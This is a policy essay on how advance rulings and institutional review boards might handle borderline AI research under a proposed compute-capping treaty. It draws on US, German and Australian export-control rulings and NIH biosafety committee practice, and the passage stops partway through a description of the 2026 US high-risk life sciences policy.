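# Advance rulings and review boards for borderline AI research

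## Why some AI research would need a ruling

An advance ruling is an official body's written answer, given before work starts, on whether a particular restriction applies to that work. Exporters ask for such rulings when they cannot tell whether a product falls under export controls. Biologists submit certain planned experiments to committees at their own universities, which serve a related purpose. AI researchers have mostly not needed such rulings, but several proposals for slowing or halting the development of more capable AI would ban some research and put more of it under monitoring. Under any such rules, some projects would come close to being restricted even though the researchers never intended to do restricted work.

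*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and a commentary on its articles. It sets out which research would have to stop and who would decide. The four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds ASI with present methods. The drafters concede that there is no political will for such a treaty today.

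Scher and colleagues propose limiting AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses (floating-point operations, or FLOP). They would rather limit it by what the finished system can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence beforehand. Developers train a large model by adjusting its billions of internal parameters on huge amounts of data. This takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can find the chips and estimate how many operations they perform. The draft treaty lets anyone run training below 10²² operations without asking. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ is banned, as is further training above 10²³ for models that predate the treaty. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² operations in roughly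 a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

### Why a limit on computation spreads to research

A cap of this kind works only if a given capability keeps requiring about the same amount of computation, but so far the amount has fallen every year. This decline, called algorithmic progress, happens as researchers find better model designs, training procedures and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which, at a threefold improvement a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

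The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and the draft treaty relies on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, puts many tests of AI ability on one scale and gives about sixfold by its main method. Anson Ho, who co-wrote both papers, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter.

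The extremes lie further apart still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation anyone has needed to match a capability level, so it captures how cheaply followers catch up with leaders. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold a year when he holds data and model size fixed. The spread matters a great deal for a cap. Simple arithmetic gives the time each rate would take to bring a capability that costs 10²⁴ operations today, the draft's ceiling, down to 10²², where nobody has to ask:

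| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | about 10 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | about 4 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | about 2½ years |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10× | 2 years |
| MIRI | 60× | a little over 1 year |

None of these numbers is solid. Ho acknowledges this about his own, noting that developers rarely publish how much computation they used, that the estimates largely miss gains from the later stages of training, and that one critic has argued the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the rate given in one of his papers.

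Yearly rates may also be misleading for this purpose. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains as developers use more computation, and computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year. Without that growth, the gains would have looked much smaller, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. If so, a cap on computation would prevent some of the progress that a research ban is meant to prevent.

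This argument deserves some caution because it extrapolates to 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. Ho also points out that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training computation, which he attributes mainly to better data. If two ideas do explain most of six years' progress, the threat to a cap is the next idea of that size. Scher and colleagues, who share this worry, cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress, and they expect little warning of the next such jump. They add that approaches outside today's neural networks might need far less computation from the start.

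*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett helped draft the treaty, so his conclusion is hardly independent. "A few months" also fits the fast estimates better than the slow ones; at Gundlach's rate, a cap could work for years without research limits. But a government that set a cap would not know which rate it faced, which is a better argument for having some research limits ready.

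### What the draft would restrict

Article VIII of the draft covers only research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed to get there;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, outside monitored facilities, or of evading the thresholds;
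- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

From here on, "restricted research" means research that a law or agreement bans or monitors because it would make AI systems more capable. The treaty's drafters also include research that would undermine inspections. A Research Controls division inside the treaty's technical body sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled Research may go ahead, but governments must monitor it and open it to the division. Banned Research must stop, and nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues offer no test for telling the two apart and leave that to the division. A researcher may therefore need to ask whether a project is restricted and, if so, which class it is in.

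Research on specific applications remains exempt, and the drafters encourage it in areas such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. But the exemption applies only if the work does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

The division must also interpret the categories and respond to questions about both boundaries, including those from individual researchers and organisations. Scher and colleagues model this role on the US agency that decides what counts as secret nuclear data, but leave open whether its answers would be binding. The division may redraw the categories, and the head of the technical body may change the boundaries immediately for thirty days if waiting would pose a security risk.

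Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each country sets up or empowers an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalises violations and runs a secure channel for reporting "inadvertent discoveries". The drafters also suggest placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, and one of their examples is projects that are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". So they expect many borderline cases.

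The wording of the ban makes rulings almost unavoidable. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting and compare it with 10²², but nobody can measure research against "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically" in the same way. Suppose a new method makes training 10% more efficient. Few people would call that dramatic, yet twelve such methods in a year would make training slightly more than three times as efficient, which is the rate of erosion that led the drafters to restrict research. A reviewer who judged each method alone would allow all twelve, and the ban would fail. "Toward" superintelligence is no easier to apply, since no one knows how far away superintelligence is.

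A blunter rule would remove much of the doubt, but it would also restrict far more projects. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a parallel treaty text, and its *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models (the most capable of their day) that would raise capability or efficiency. The article does not use the words "significantly" or "dramatically", and it has no exemption for applications. The November draft uses those adverbs to try to keep its ban narrow, so someone has to decide case by case what they mean.

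### Three projects near the line

A project is borderline if informed people reading the same rule could disagree about whether the rule permits it. The three examples below are invented.

Project A is interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. A university team wants to know which parts of a language model do what, so it removes connections a few at a time, a technique called pruning, and checks what the model can no longer do. The team then finds that its method can predict which connections a new model will never need. Leaving them out from the start cuts the cost of training general models by, say, a third. The team was not trying to improve capability, but it has found a cheaper way to train general-purpose AI. It is unclear whether a third counts as "dramatic". The reporting channel in Article IX would help the team once it has made the discovery, but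 the team could not use it beforehand to find out whether to run the study or how much of the method it could later publish.

In project B, a hospital group wants an AI system that reads scans. Labelled scans are scarce, so its engineers develop a training method that reaches the same accuracy with a tenth of the data. The drafters give medical diagnosis as an example of exempt work. But the exemption depends on what the research does, whatever its purpose, and a method that learns more from each example may also work on text. Ho argues that better data has driven much of the recent progress in language models, so this is more than a remote worry. A separate article of the draft allows special permission for medical technology, but that article concerns the size of training runs. Whether the hospital may develop and publish the method depends on Article VIII.

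Project C is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A safety group assembles several hundred long tasks that would each take a skilled person days, and writes software that scores the results automatically. The group wants to find out when AI systems can work alone for long stretches, which a regulator would also want to know. But a developer can train a model on the same tasks by rewarding it for each success, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including training environments of this general sort. A test is not literally a "method for training", but given its likely use, it could be a valuable ingredient of one, and the draft's definition of the methods behind frontier models includes data generation.

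### Rulings, licences and the alternatives

One option for the hospital group is to read the rule, decide for itself that the exemption covers its method, and start work. This is called self-classification. It is quick and free, but the researcher bears the risk of being wrong if someone later disagrees.

The group can instead describe the project to the Research Controls division and ask for an advance ruling. The ruling only determines whether the restriction applies, whereas a licence gives permission to do something restricted. The two are easy to confuse because both arrive as a letter from an office. If the division told the hospital that its method was unrestricted, the hospital would need nothing further. If the division called it Controlled, the draft would let the work continue under monitoring, though a stricter law might require a licence. The draft does contain something very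 like a licence elsewhere, in the written approval that inspectors give to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

The remaining option is a review board at the hospital. A review board is a standing committee, usually inside the research institution, that must assess certain projects before or as they start. Its members can walk down the corridor and ask the engineers what they are doing, which staff at a central office cannot do, but they also work for the same employer as the engineers.

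### The law in December 2026

No government appeared to be issuing advance rulings on AI research as of December 2026. News coverage that autumn dealt mainly with the United States and Britain, so an office in China, South Korea or the European Union could have been missed.

However, bills to prohibit superintelligent AI were under discussion in both countries, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, reached the Senate on 23 September and the House a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until the department had staff and safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence and systems that could help create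 it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes what would follow the pause as a permit process, which is a form of licensing and would not change the need for rulings.

That need could be acute because people who recklessly break certain provisions would face up to twenty years in prison, and the definitions are already in dispute. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI now in use has the traits the bill would ban. Both versions were still in committee in November, and a standing executive order rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that the shape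 of any AI legislation was still unclear.

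## How export-control offices issue rulings

Export-control offices already answer questions similar to those a restriction on AI research would raise. In the United States, an exporter who wants a ruling must first work out which of two departments to ask. The State Department licenses exports of the defence articles and services that the President designates under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports under separate regulations, according to BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request*. Those regulations mostly cover goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military.

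The State Department maintains the US Munitions List and the Commerce Department maintains the Commerce Control List, so an exporter may need two rulings. A jurisdiction determination settles which department's rules govern an item. A classification then places the item in a category on that department's list, which determines what the exporter has to do. In 2015 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described a common list and a common set of regulations as an ultimate objective of its reforms, but the two lists are still separate.

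Exporters must first try to answer both questions themselves. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a foreign company that holds an American item and has no reliable information about the item's status must determine that status itself. It should check with the manufacturer, try to resolve any difference of interpretation, and request a ruling from State if it is still in doubt.

### Asking the State Department

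Exporters who doubt whether the munitions list covers an article or service can ask the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls for a ruling under the *Commodity jurisdiction* section of the Code of Federal Regulations. They can also ask the department to reconsider something already on the list, though it must give Congress thirty days' notice before removing any item.

Anyone may file a request, even without registering with the directorate. In practice, the department generally accepts requests only from the manufacturer or someone it has authorised, because the manufacturer knows the item's development history and past sales. If the manufacturer is unavailable or does not reply, the applicant can send a letter explaining why there is no authorisation. The U.S. State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) describes complaints that this practice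 stops citizens from using the form to report exports they believe are illegal. The department replied that citizens should send a tip instead. An office that rules on AI research would also have to decide who may request a ruling, since a rival laboratory or a worried colleague might want one on somebody else's project.

Form DS-4076 has sixteen blocks. Under the U.S. State Department's *Instructions for Preparing and Submitting Form DS-4076*, the applicant chooses a type of item, with options including a service, information, and software, which covers algorithms. The applicant describes the item, what it does and how it operates, and attaches a flowchart if it is software. Other blocks cover whether the developers knew of a military use, how far development has got, who paid for it, and whether anyone has bought the item for military or civilian use in the past five years. The applicant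 can also suggest a category on either department's list and give reasons.

According to its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission*, the U.S. State Department expects about 300 requests a year and has three employees process them. It estimates that each request takes four hours to prepare. That sounds short for a form that asks for so much, and the estimate assumes that companies already have most of the information in their records.

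The directorate tells the Defense and Commerce departments when a case opens and when it closes, and consults them in between. It can bring in other agencies and industry too. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* requires officials to take account of:

- the item's form and fit, which roughly mean its shape and materials and how it connects physically to other things;
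- its function and performance capability, meaning what it does and how well;
- other information from the applicant, including the history of its design, development and use.

Two similar components may receive different rulings because of their design history, for example if one began as a part for a fighter aircraft. The munitions list also has a category that allows the State Department to control an item that appears nowhere else on the list, if the item gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. In deciding this, officials consider the item's function and performance and how other countries control such items.

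The directorate must give a preliminary response within ten working days of receiving a complete request. If 45 days pass without a final determination, the applicant may write to the director of the policy office to request expedited processing. The applicant may continue exporting in the meantime, but the department strongly encourages treating the item as a munition and obtaining any licence a munition would need.

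An applicant who disagrees with a ruling can appeal to the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Defense Trade Controls, who heads the directorate that issued it and must reply in writing within thirty days. The applicant can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs, but the procedure offers no appeal outside the State Department. The department generally publishes the item's name, description and manufacturer, along with the result and date, though applicants can ask it to withhold details.

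### Asking the Commerce Department

BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* normally limits a classification request to six items and requires the applicant to propose a category for each and explain the choice. The explanation must follow the technical parameters in the category's entry. If an entry covered machines above a certain precision, for example, the applicant would give the machine's precision and attach specifications so BIS could check it. Applicants who cannot propose a category must say which ambiguities or deficiencies prevented them. An AI research office could usefully copy this last requirement, because it would learn from the answers where its rules were unclear.

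BIS replies with the item's category, down to the subparagraph if necessary, or finds that no entry on the list describes the item. Unlisted items carry the label EAR99 and usually need no licence. Each answer has a tracking number, which exporters can quote in later paperwork. BIS nominally has 14 days to classify an item, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*.

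A company that knows its item's category but is unsure whether it can make a particular sale can ask BIS for a separate answer, called an advisory opinion. BIS has 30 days to give it. The company describes the buyer, the destination and the intended use, and BIS advises whether the sale needs a licence and whether it would be likely to grant one. The opinion does not commit BIS to granting the licence later. Companies can also request an advisory opinion on the meaning of any other part of the regulations.

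Since January 2025 the classification rules have also let a developer ask BIS to confirm that its AI model falls outside a new category of controlled AI technology. A model qualifies if training it took fewer operations than are needed to match the most advanced openly published model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. This procedure is part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce said in May 2025 it would not enforce. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect after that decision, so the procedure still existed in May 2026, although Commerce was not enforcing the control.

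The procedure is the nearest thing in American export rules to a ruling on AI. Such a ruling is manageable because the developer asks about a finished model and can report how many operations its training used, so BIS does not have to predict what anyone will discover. BIS still has to judge which published model is the most advanced and how many operations it would take to match it, a number that falls as algorithms improve.

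### When a request reaches the wrong office

BIS expects applicants to settle jurisdiction before they ask for a classification. Suppose a company skips that step and BIS classifies an infrared camera that belongs on the munitions list. Exporting the camera without State's permission would still be a violation, although a reasonable manager might mistake the official classification letter for clearance. The company may not cite the letter as evidence that the government has put the camera under Commerce's rules. Similarly, nobody may cite an advisory opinion to show that an item lies outside another agency's control.

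The regulations make it easy to mistake a classification for a ruling that an item is subject to Commerce's regulations. Commerce's rule on processing times describes a classification as telling the applicant whether the item is subject to those regulations, but its rule on how to apply states that a classification does not determine this. To catch the resulting confusion, Form DS-4076 asks whether Commerce has already classified the item and requests a copy of the classification.

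An exporter who goes to State first runs less risk, because State consults Commerce before deciding. But according to BIS's *Commodity Jurisdiction*, the decision only identifies the proper licensing authority and does not permit the export. If State decides that Commerce has jurisdiction over the camera, the company may still have to classify it and perhaps apply for a licence.

The draft treaty on superintelligence could create a similar problem, because it divides the work between the Research Controls division and the national agencies. The hospital group in project B would naturally write to its national agency about its training method, but a reassuring reply might mean little if the division saw the method differently. It would be safer to have one address for all requests and make the offices sort out jurisdiction among themselves.

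### Why academics seldom ask

Researchers could use both American procedures, and the State Department's form has a box for university funding. But most academics have little reason to use them, because both departments exempt research whose results the researchers are free to publish.

Commerce exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, in the text current since January 2025, defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The subject and potential usefulness of the research don't matter. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, intending to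 publish is enough even if no journal accepts the paper, and a large segment of academic research is fundamental.

The exemption covers only the results of the research, so a laboratory that brings in controlled technology may still need a licence to share it with foreign colleagues. A sponsor may read a paper before publication to protect its confidential information or patent rights, as long as the patent check delays publication only temporarily. If the sponsor can veto the paper, the exemption does not apply until the veto expires.

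State's exemption is narrower than Commerce's. *Public domain*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the research to take place at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States, so a company laboratory doing identical work could use Commerce's exemption but not this part of State's. Research also stops being fundamental if the university accepts restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific controls on who may see the results.

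These exemptions would not suit a ban on AI research. Suppose the university team in project A intends to publish a way of training general models with less computation. The publication would be exempt from both departments' controls, and the team would probably never open either form. Under the draft treaty, if the method counted as banned research, publishing it would be a separate violation. Export controls can exempt openly published work because they mostly aim to limit what particular foreign buyers can get. A cap on computation, however, is weakened more as more people read about a method that needs less of it.

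If the team became worried about its method and decided to keep it confidential, the method would become subject to the export regulations under Commerce's rule, provided it is the kind of technology they cover. The team would not necessarily need a licence, but it would have taken on legal duties by being careful. A system for AI research should reward a team for holding back a finding until it has asked for a ruling, so the exemption could not depend on intent to publish.

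### Project A on the State Department's form

Without the exemption, project A's team would need a procedure for getting a ruling. If the Research Controls division adopted form DS-4076 and replaced the munitions list with the draft treaty's categories of restricted research, the team would apply before starting its pruning experiments.

| What the form asks | Counterpart for project A | Can the team answer before starting? |
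|---|---|---|
| Name, model and version number | Title and date of the research plan | Yes, until the plan changes |
| What the item is and how it works | The planned experiments | Yes for the experiments, no for the findings |
| Whether the developers knew of a military use | Whether the team knows of a use in training general models | Yes: it knows of none |
| Comparable products available elsewhere | Published methods for removing connections | Yes |
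| Funding | Who pays for the research | Yes |
| Sales in the past five years | None | No |
| Performance capability | How much cheaper training becomes | No |

The questions about background carry over well to AI research. A review board would want to know whether a company that trains frontier models funded the project, and whether the team has a string of earlier papers on making training cheaper. Comparing the project with what is already available is also useful, since repeating a published technique probably adds little. In place of a suggested category, the team could name the kind of restricted research that looks closest and argue that its project falls short of it.

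Form and fit have no real equivalent in research, which has no shape or connectors. An official can do without them, as State already does when it rules on software. Losing performance capability is far more serious. A State Department official can read a camera's resolution off a data sheet, but the figure that would decide project A, a one-third cut in the cost of training, does not exist until the team has done the work. The team would truthfully write that it expected no such result, and the division might reasonably allow the project. Its ruling would then rest on a description that was out of date a few months later.

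Products change too, but a manufacturer knows when it has built a new version and can ask for another ruling. In a research project, the change that matters may be a single line in a table of results, and the team may not notice its significance for weeks. The four-hour estimate also doesn't fit a project that has not begun, because it assumes that the information is already in a company's files, and the most important part of that information does not exist yet.

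American export rulings sometimes cover activities. The State Department can rule on services, such as giving foreigners technical help or training, but it judges a service by its connection to a defence article. BIS's advisory opinions come closer to ruling on a planned activity, since a company describes a future transaction and learns whether the rules would apply. Both depend on an item whose properties officials can look up. Project A has no such item at the start, but it might have one later, when there is a method, some code and a draft paper to examine.

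The division could therefore rule on the planned experiments at the start and require the team to come back if specified results appeared, for example if the method began to predict which connections a new model would never need. It would then rule on the method before publication, much as State rules on a piece of software. Somebody would still have to guess, at the first ruling, which results to watch for.

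### How Germany and Australia treat universities

Germany's export authority, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), gives researchers more direct help. Its guide *Exportkontrolle und Academia* (2025) advises them to start with their own institution's export-control office and lists a BAFA contact for general questions from academics. The guide is not legally binding, and prosecutors or courts may take a different view. Breaking export-control rules can bring up to five years in prison, and in some cases ten. For formal answers, BAFA offers a product-related statement on its control lists, according to a contents list in a BAFA overview. The statement's name suggests that it too deals with items.

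Germany's exemption is narrower than the American ones. It covers work done mainly to gain knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. WorldECR's *Germany publishes guidance on innovation and export control* reports that calling a project "basic research" is not enough to qualify it. An intention to publish does not automatically remove the need for a permit either. In one worked case, BAFA considers a professor whose report contains technology essential for making a product on the control list. Publishing the report counts as an export if people abroad can obtain it, so her university has to apply for a permit. Emailing the draft to a co-author in South Africa would also need a permit.

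BAFA adds that scientific papers rarely meet the lists' very specific criteria. For findings too new for any list to cover, it recommends that researchers consider possible weapons-related uses before making them public. This is close to what project A needs, because the check happens once the team has a result and applies even if nobody foresaw that result when writing the rules. As it stands, though, the researchers would be checking their own work.

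Australia's research exemption has moved closer to the American one. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), the 2021 control list exempted basic scientific research but not work directed primarily at a practical aim. The 2024 list exempts both basic and applied research if the researchers intend to disclose the results publicly and no defence or security restrictions on disclosure apply. The hospital group's training method in project B would have failed the older test because it has a practical aim, but would pass the newer one if the group meant to publish. Neither test depends on what the method could do for a general language model, which a restriction on AI research would need to take into account.

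Where the exemption does not apply, an Australian university can ask the Defence department for an advance assessment. Under the procedure at UNSW (2022), a university in Sydney, applications for assessment against the control list go through the same online portal as permit applications. ANU's *Defence export controls and your research* describes a self-assessment tool on the same portal. Individual researchers keep primary responsibility because they are considered to have the expertise to decide whether their work needs a permit.

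The official assessment concerns the technology, while universities look at what researchers do with it. Both matter under Australian law, according to the University of Newcastle's *Export controls*. The University of New England's *DEC Decision Making Chart* starts with the research or teaching activity, then covers whether it involves anything on the control list. Research office staff review doubtful cases with the researcher. The chart provides for periodic checks throughout a project, even if it needs no permit.

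## How biosafety committees review research inside institutions

American biologists usually seek approval from a committee at their own university, rather than from a government office, before they alter a microbe's genes. These institutional biosafety committees can approve an experiment, attach conditions to it or refer it to the government. They have worked under one set of national rules since the 1970s.

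The rules grew out of a worry in the early 1970s, when scientists had learned to splice genes from one organism into another and nobody knew what would happen if an altered organism escaped from a laboratory. Leading researchers put off some of the experiments and met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, where most of them agreed that the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, published its Guidelines the next year. According to Granted's *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, NIH designed the Guidelines and the committees to address the risk of escape. In one way this is closer to AI research than export control is, because the people who wrote the rules were also dealing with experiments whose results nobody knew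 yet.

The Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made in the laboratory. NIH (2026) describes them as a condition of its grants, so they bind every institution that takes NIH support and does this kind of work. Companies that take no NIH money do not have to follow them, although some set up committees anyway.

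A committee needs at least five members, who together must know enough about the techniques to judge the risk. At least two must have no other tie to the institution. They represent the people who live nearby, who would be the first to suffer if something escaped. The other members are usually colleagues of the scientists whose work they review, which creates conflicts of interest. An AI board could easily copy these numbers, but it is harder to say whom its two outsiders would represent, because a way to train general models with less computation is no more dangerous to the laboratory's neighbours than to anyone else. It might be better to choose the outsiders from whichever agency enforces the cap on computation.

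### Four levels of review

The Guidelines sort experiments by who must approve them and when. The examples below for the upper levels follow two summaries that universities published for their own researchers, MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet* (2013) and one from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026).

| What the researcher needs | Section | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from both NIH and the committee before starting | III-A, III-B | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if the microbe is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control; cloning genes for extremely potent toxins |
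| Approval from the committee before starting | III-C, III-D | Transferring modified genetic material into a human volunteer; altering microbes that cause human disease |
| Notice to the committee when the work starts | III-E | Low-risk work that fits none of the other sections |
| Nothing | III-F | Work that NIH has listed as exempt, in a list that it revises from time to time |

Much of this sorting depends on established facts. A toxin gene needs NIH's approval if the toxin's LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, is below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Two committees with the same toxicology data should therefore reach the same answer. NIH also sorts microbes into Risk Groups, from 1 (not known to cause disease in healthy adults) to 4 (serious disease, usually with no treatment). AI research has no similar classification for training methods.

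Local advice can drift from the national rules. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists human gene transfer among the experiments that need NIH's approval, but NIH's own heading for that section mentions only the biosafety committee's approval. The Oregon guide may reflect an older arrangement, since NIH proposed in 2018 to end national review of such trials. At worst, the mistake would lead a researcher to seek an unnecessary approval. The guide also advises researchers who are unsure which category their work falls into to register it. That is sensible when the office is on campus and registration is routine, and an AI board could adopt the same advice from the start.

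### One experiment, from registration to amendment

Suppose a laboratory studies a bacterium that causes food poisoning and belongs to Risk Group 2. The scientist in charge wants to add a gene for a fluorescent protein so that her students can watch the bacterium enter human cells in a dish. (The example is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.)

She registers the project with the committee. Her form describes the bacterium, the added gene and how the students will insert it, and lists the rooms and the people. She proposes category III-D, because she is altering a microbe that causes disease. She also proposes a level of containment, which can range from Biosafety Level 1, an ordinary teaching laboratory, to Level 4, where people work in sealed suits or cabinets.

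The committee starts its risk assessment from the Risk Group and adjusts for any risk the experiment adds. A glowing protein probably does not make the bacterium more harmful, but shaking or spinning a liquid culture throws off fine droplets that a student could inhale. The committee approves the project at Level 2 on condition that students complete training first and do those steps inside a ventilated safety cabinet. If a student later splashes the culture in his eye, the university must report it to NIH and the committee immediately.

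Eight months later she wants to change the plan. Only a few bacteria take up the new gene, and the usual way to find them is to add a second gene, for resistance to an antibiotic, and then kill the rest with the drug. She files an amendment to do this. The committee has to find out whether doctors use that antibiotic against this bacterium, and whether the bacterium already acquires the resistance in nature. If the drug matters for treatment and the bacterium doesn't acquire the resistance naturally, she needs NIH's approval as well. Otherwise the committee can decide alone.

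The amendment is the part of the procedure an AI board would most need. It works here because the scientist knows she is changing the plan, and because a microbiologist on the committee can answer the decisive question from published work. It also depends on the scientist's honesty and attention, since the committee learns of the second gene only if she reports it.

### Public minutes and a new rulebook

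Until recently, outsiders could see little of this review. According to the University of Maine (2025), NIH issued a notice on 28 March 2025 that requires institutions to publish the approved minutes of all committee meetings held on or after 1 June 2025. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, adds that NIH would publish the membership of all active committees from that date.

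Published minutes let one committee see how another handled a similar experiment, and let neighbours check whether anyone asked hard questions. An AI board could not always publish full minutes. If it stopped a project because its pruning method made training cheaper, readers could learn roughly how the method worked from minutes that explained the decision. The board could instead publish the result with a general reason and send the full record to the national office.

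NIH also wants to replace the Guidelines. It launched its Biosafety Modernization Initiative on 9 September 2025 (NIH, 2025). After six regional listening sessions and more than two hundred comments, it released a draft policy on 19 August 2026. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH says it wants to extend oversight to all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October, and on 24 November Harvard Medical School still listed the draft as under consideration.

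The largest change is in scope. At present a committee must review work on the food-poisoning bacterium once someone alters its genes, but the Guidelines do not cover the same bacterium straight from a patient. They regulate the technique of altering genes because that technique worried people in 1975. The draft would also cover unmodified disease agents, and would drop genetically modified plants, along with plant diseases that do not affect humans. A rule on AI research could make the same mistake by naming today's training methods and missing whatever replaces them. The draft treaty partly avoids this because it defines restricted research mostly by what the research would achieve, but that definition is vague, so rulings are needed to apply it.

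The draft also redraws who decides what:

- **Delegated review.** The whole committee must now review every project that needs approval. Under the draft, one member or a few could approve certain classes of work for it, including research with unmodified Risk Group 2 agents and with modified Risk Group 1 agents.
- **Lower containment.** A committee now needs NIH's approval before it relaxes containment for any project. It could decide alone for Risk Group 2, while NIH would keep the first decision on Risk Groups 3 and 4.
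- **Accidents.** Minor ones would no longer go to NIH, but institutions would have to post every report on a public website.
- **Assurances.** Each institution would give NIH a written promise of compliance, which NIH would have to approve every four years.

Lists like this create their own borderline cases. The glowing bacterium is a modified Risk Group 2 organism, and NIH's summary of the delegated classes does not mention those. But the summary includes research with plasmids (small rings of DNA) that carry reporter genes, and the gene for a fluorescent protein is a reporter gene. If the students used a plasmid, the scientist could argue for the quick route and a cautious committee chair could refuse it.

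### A second review for dangerous pathogens

A biosafety committee mainly considers whether an organism could infect the people who handle it or escape the building. But a contained experiment can still produce a result that would help someone start an epidemic. Biologists call research that has both a legitimate purpose and an obvious harmful use "dual-use," and the US government has set up a separate review for it.

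The US government added this layer of review in stages. It issued a policy for its own agencies in 2012 and one for research institutions in 2014, when it also paused funding for some experiments of this type. Guidance on federal review of the most dangerous work followed in 2017. In May 2024 the White House combined these into a single policy with two categories. The institution's own review entity and the funding agency reviewed research in the first category. The second category covered research that might make pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic, and those projects also needed department-level federal review.

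The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means, roughly, making a disease agent more harmful or more easily spread. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's notice on the 2024 policy and announced that NIH would no longer accept applications for such research. The University of Maine's *research compliance* page quotes the next notice, of 18 June, under which NIH would end support for such projects in countries of concern or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend the rest. The notice also told grant holders to review their ongoing work.

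The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal money may not pay for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that could "potentially" have such an outcome may go ahead, but only after review:

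1. Before applying for money, the scientist in charge decides whether the project falls into either group and signs a statement to that effect.
2. If it might, the scientist and the institution's review entity, which has at least five members with relevant expertise, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
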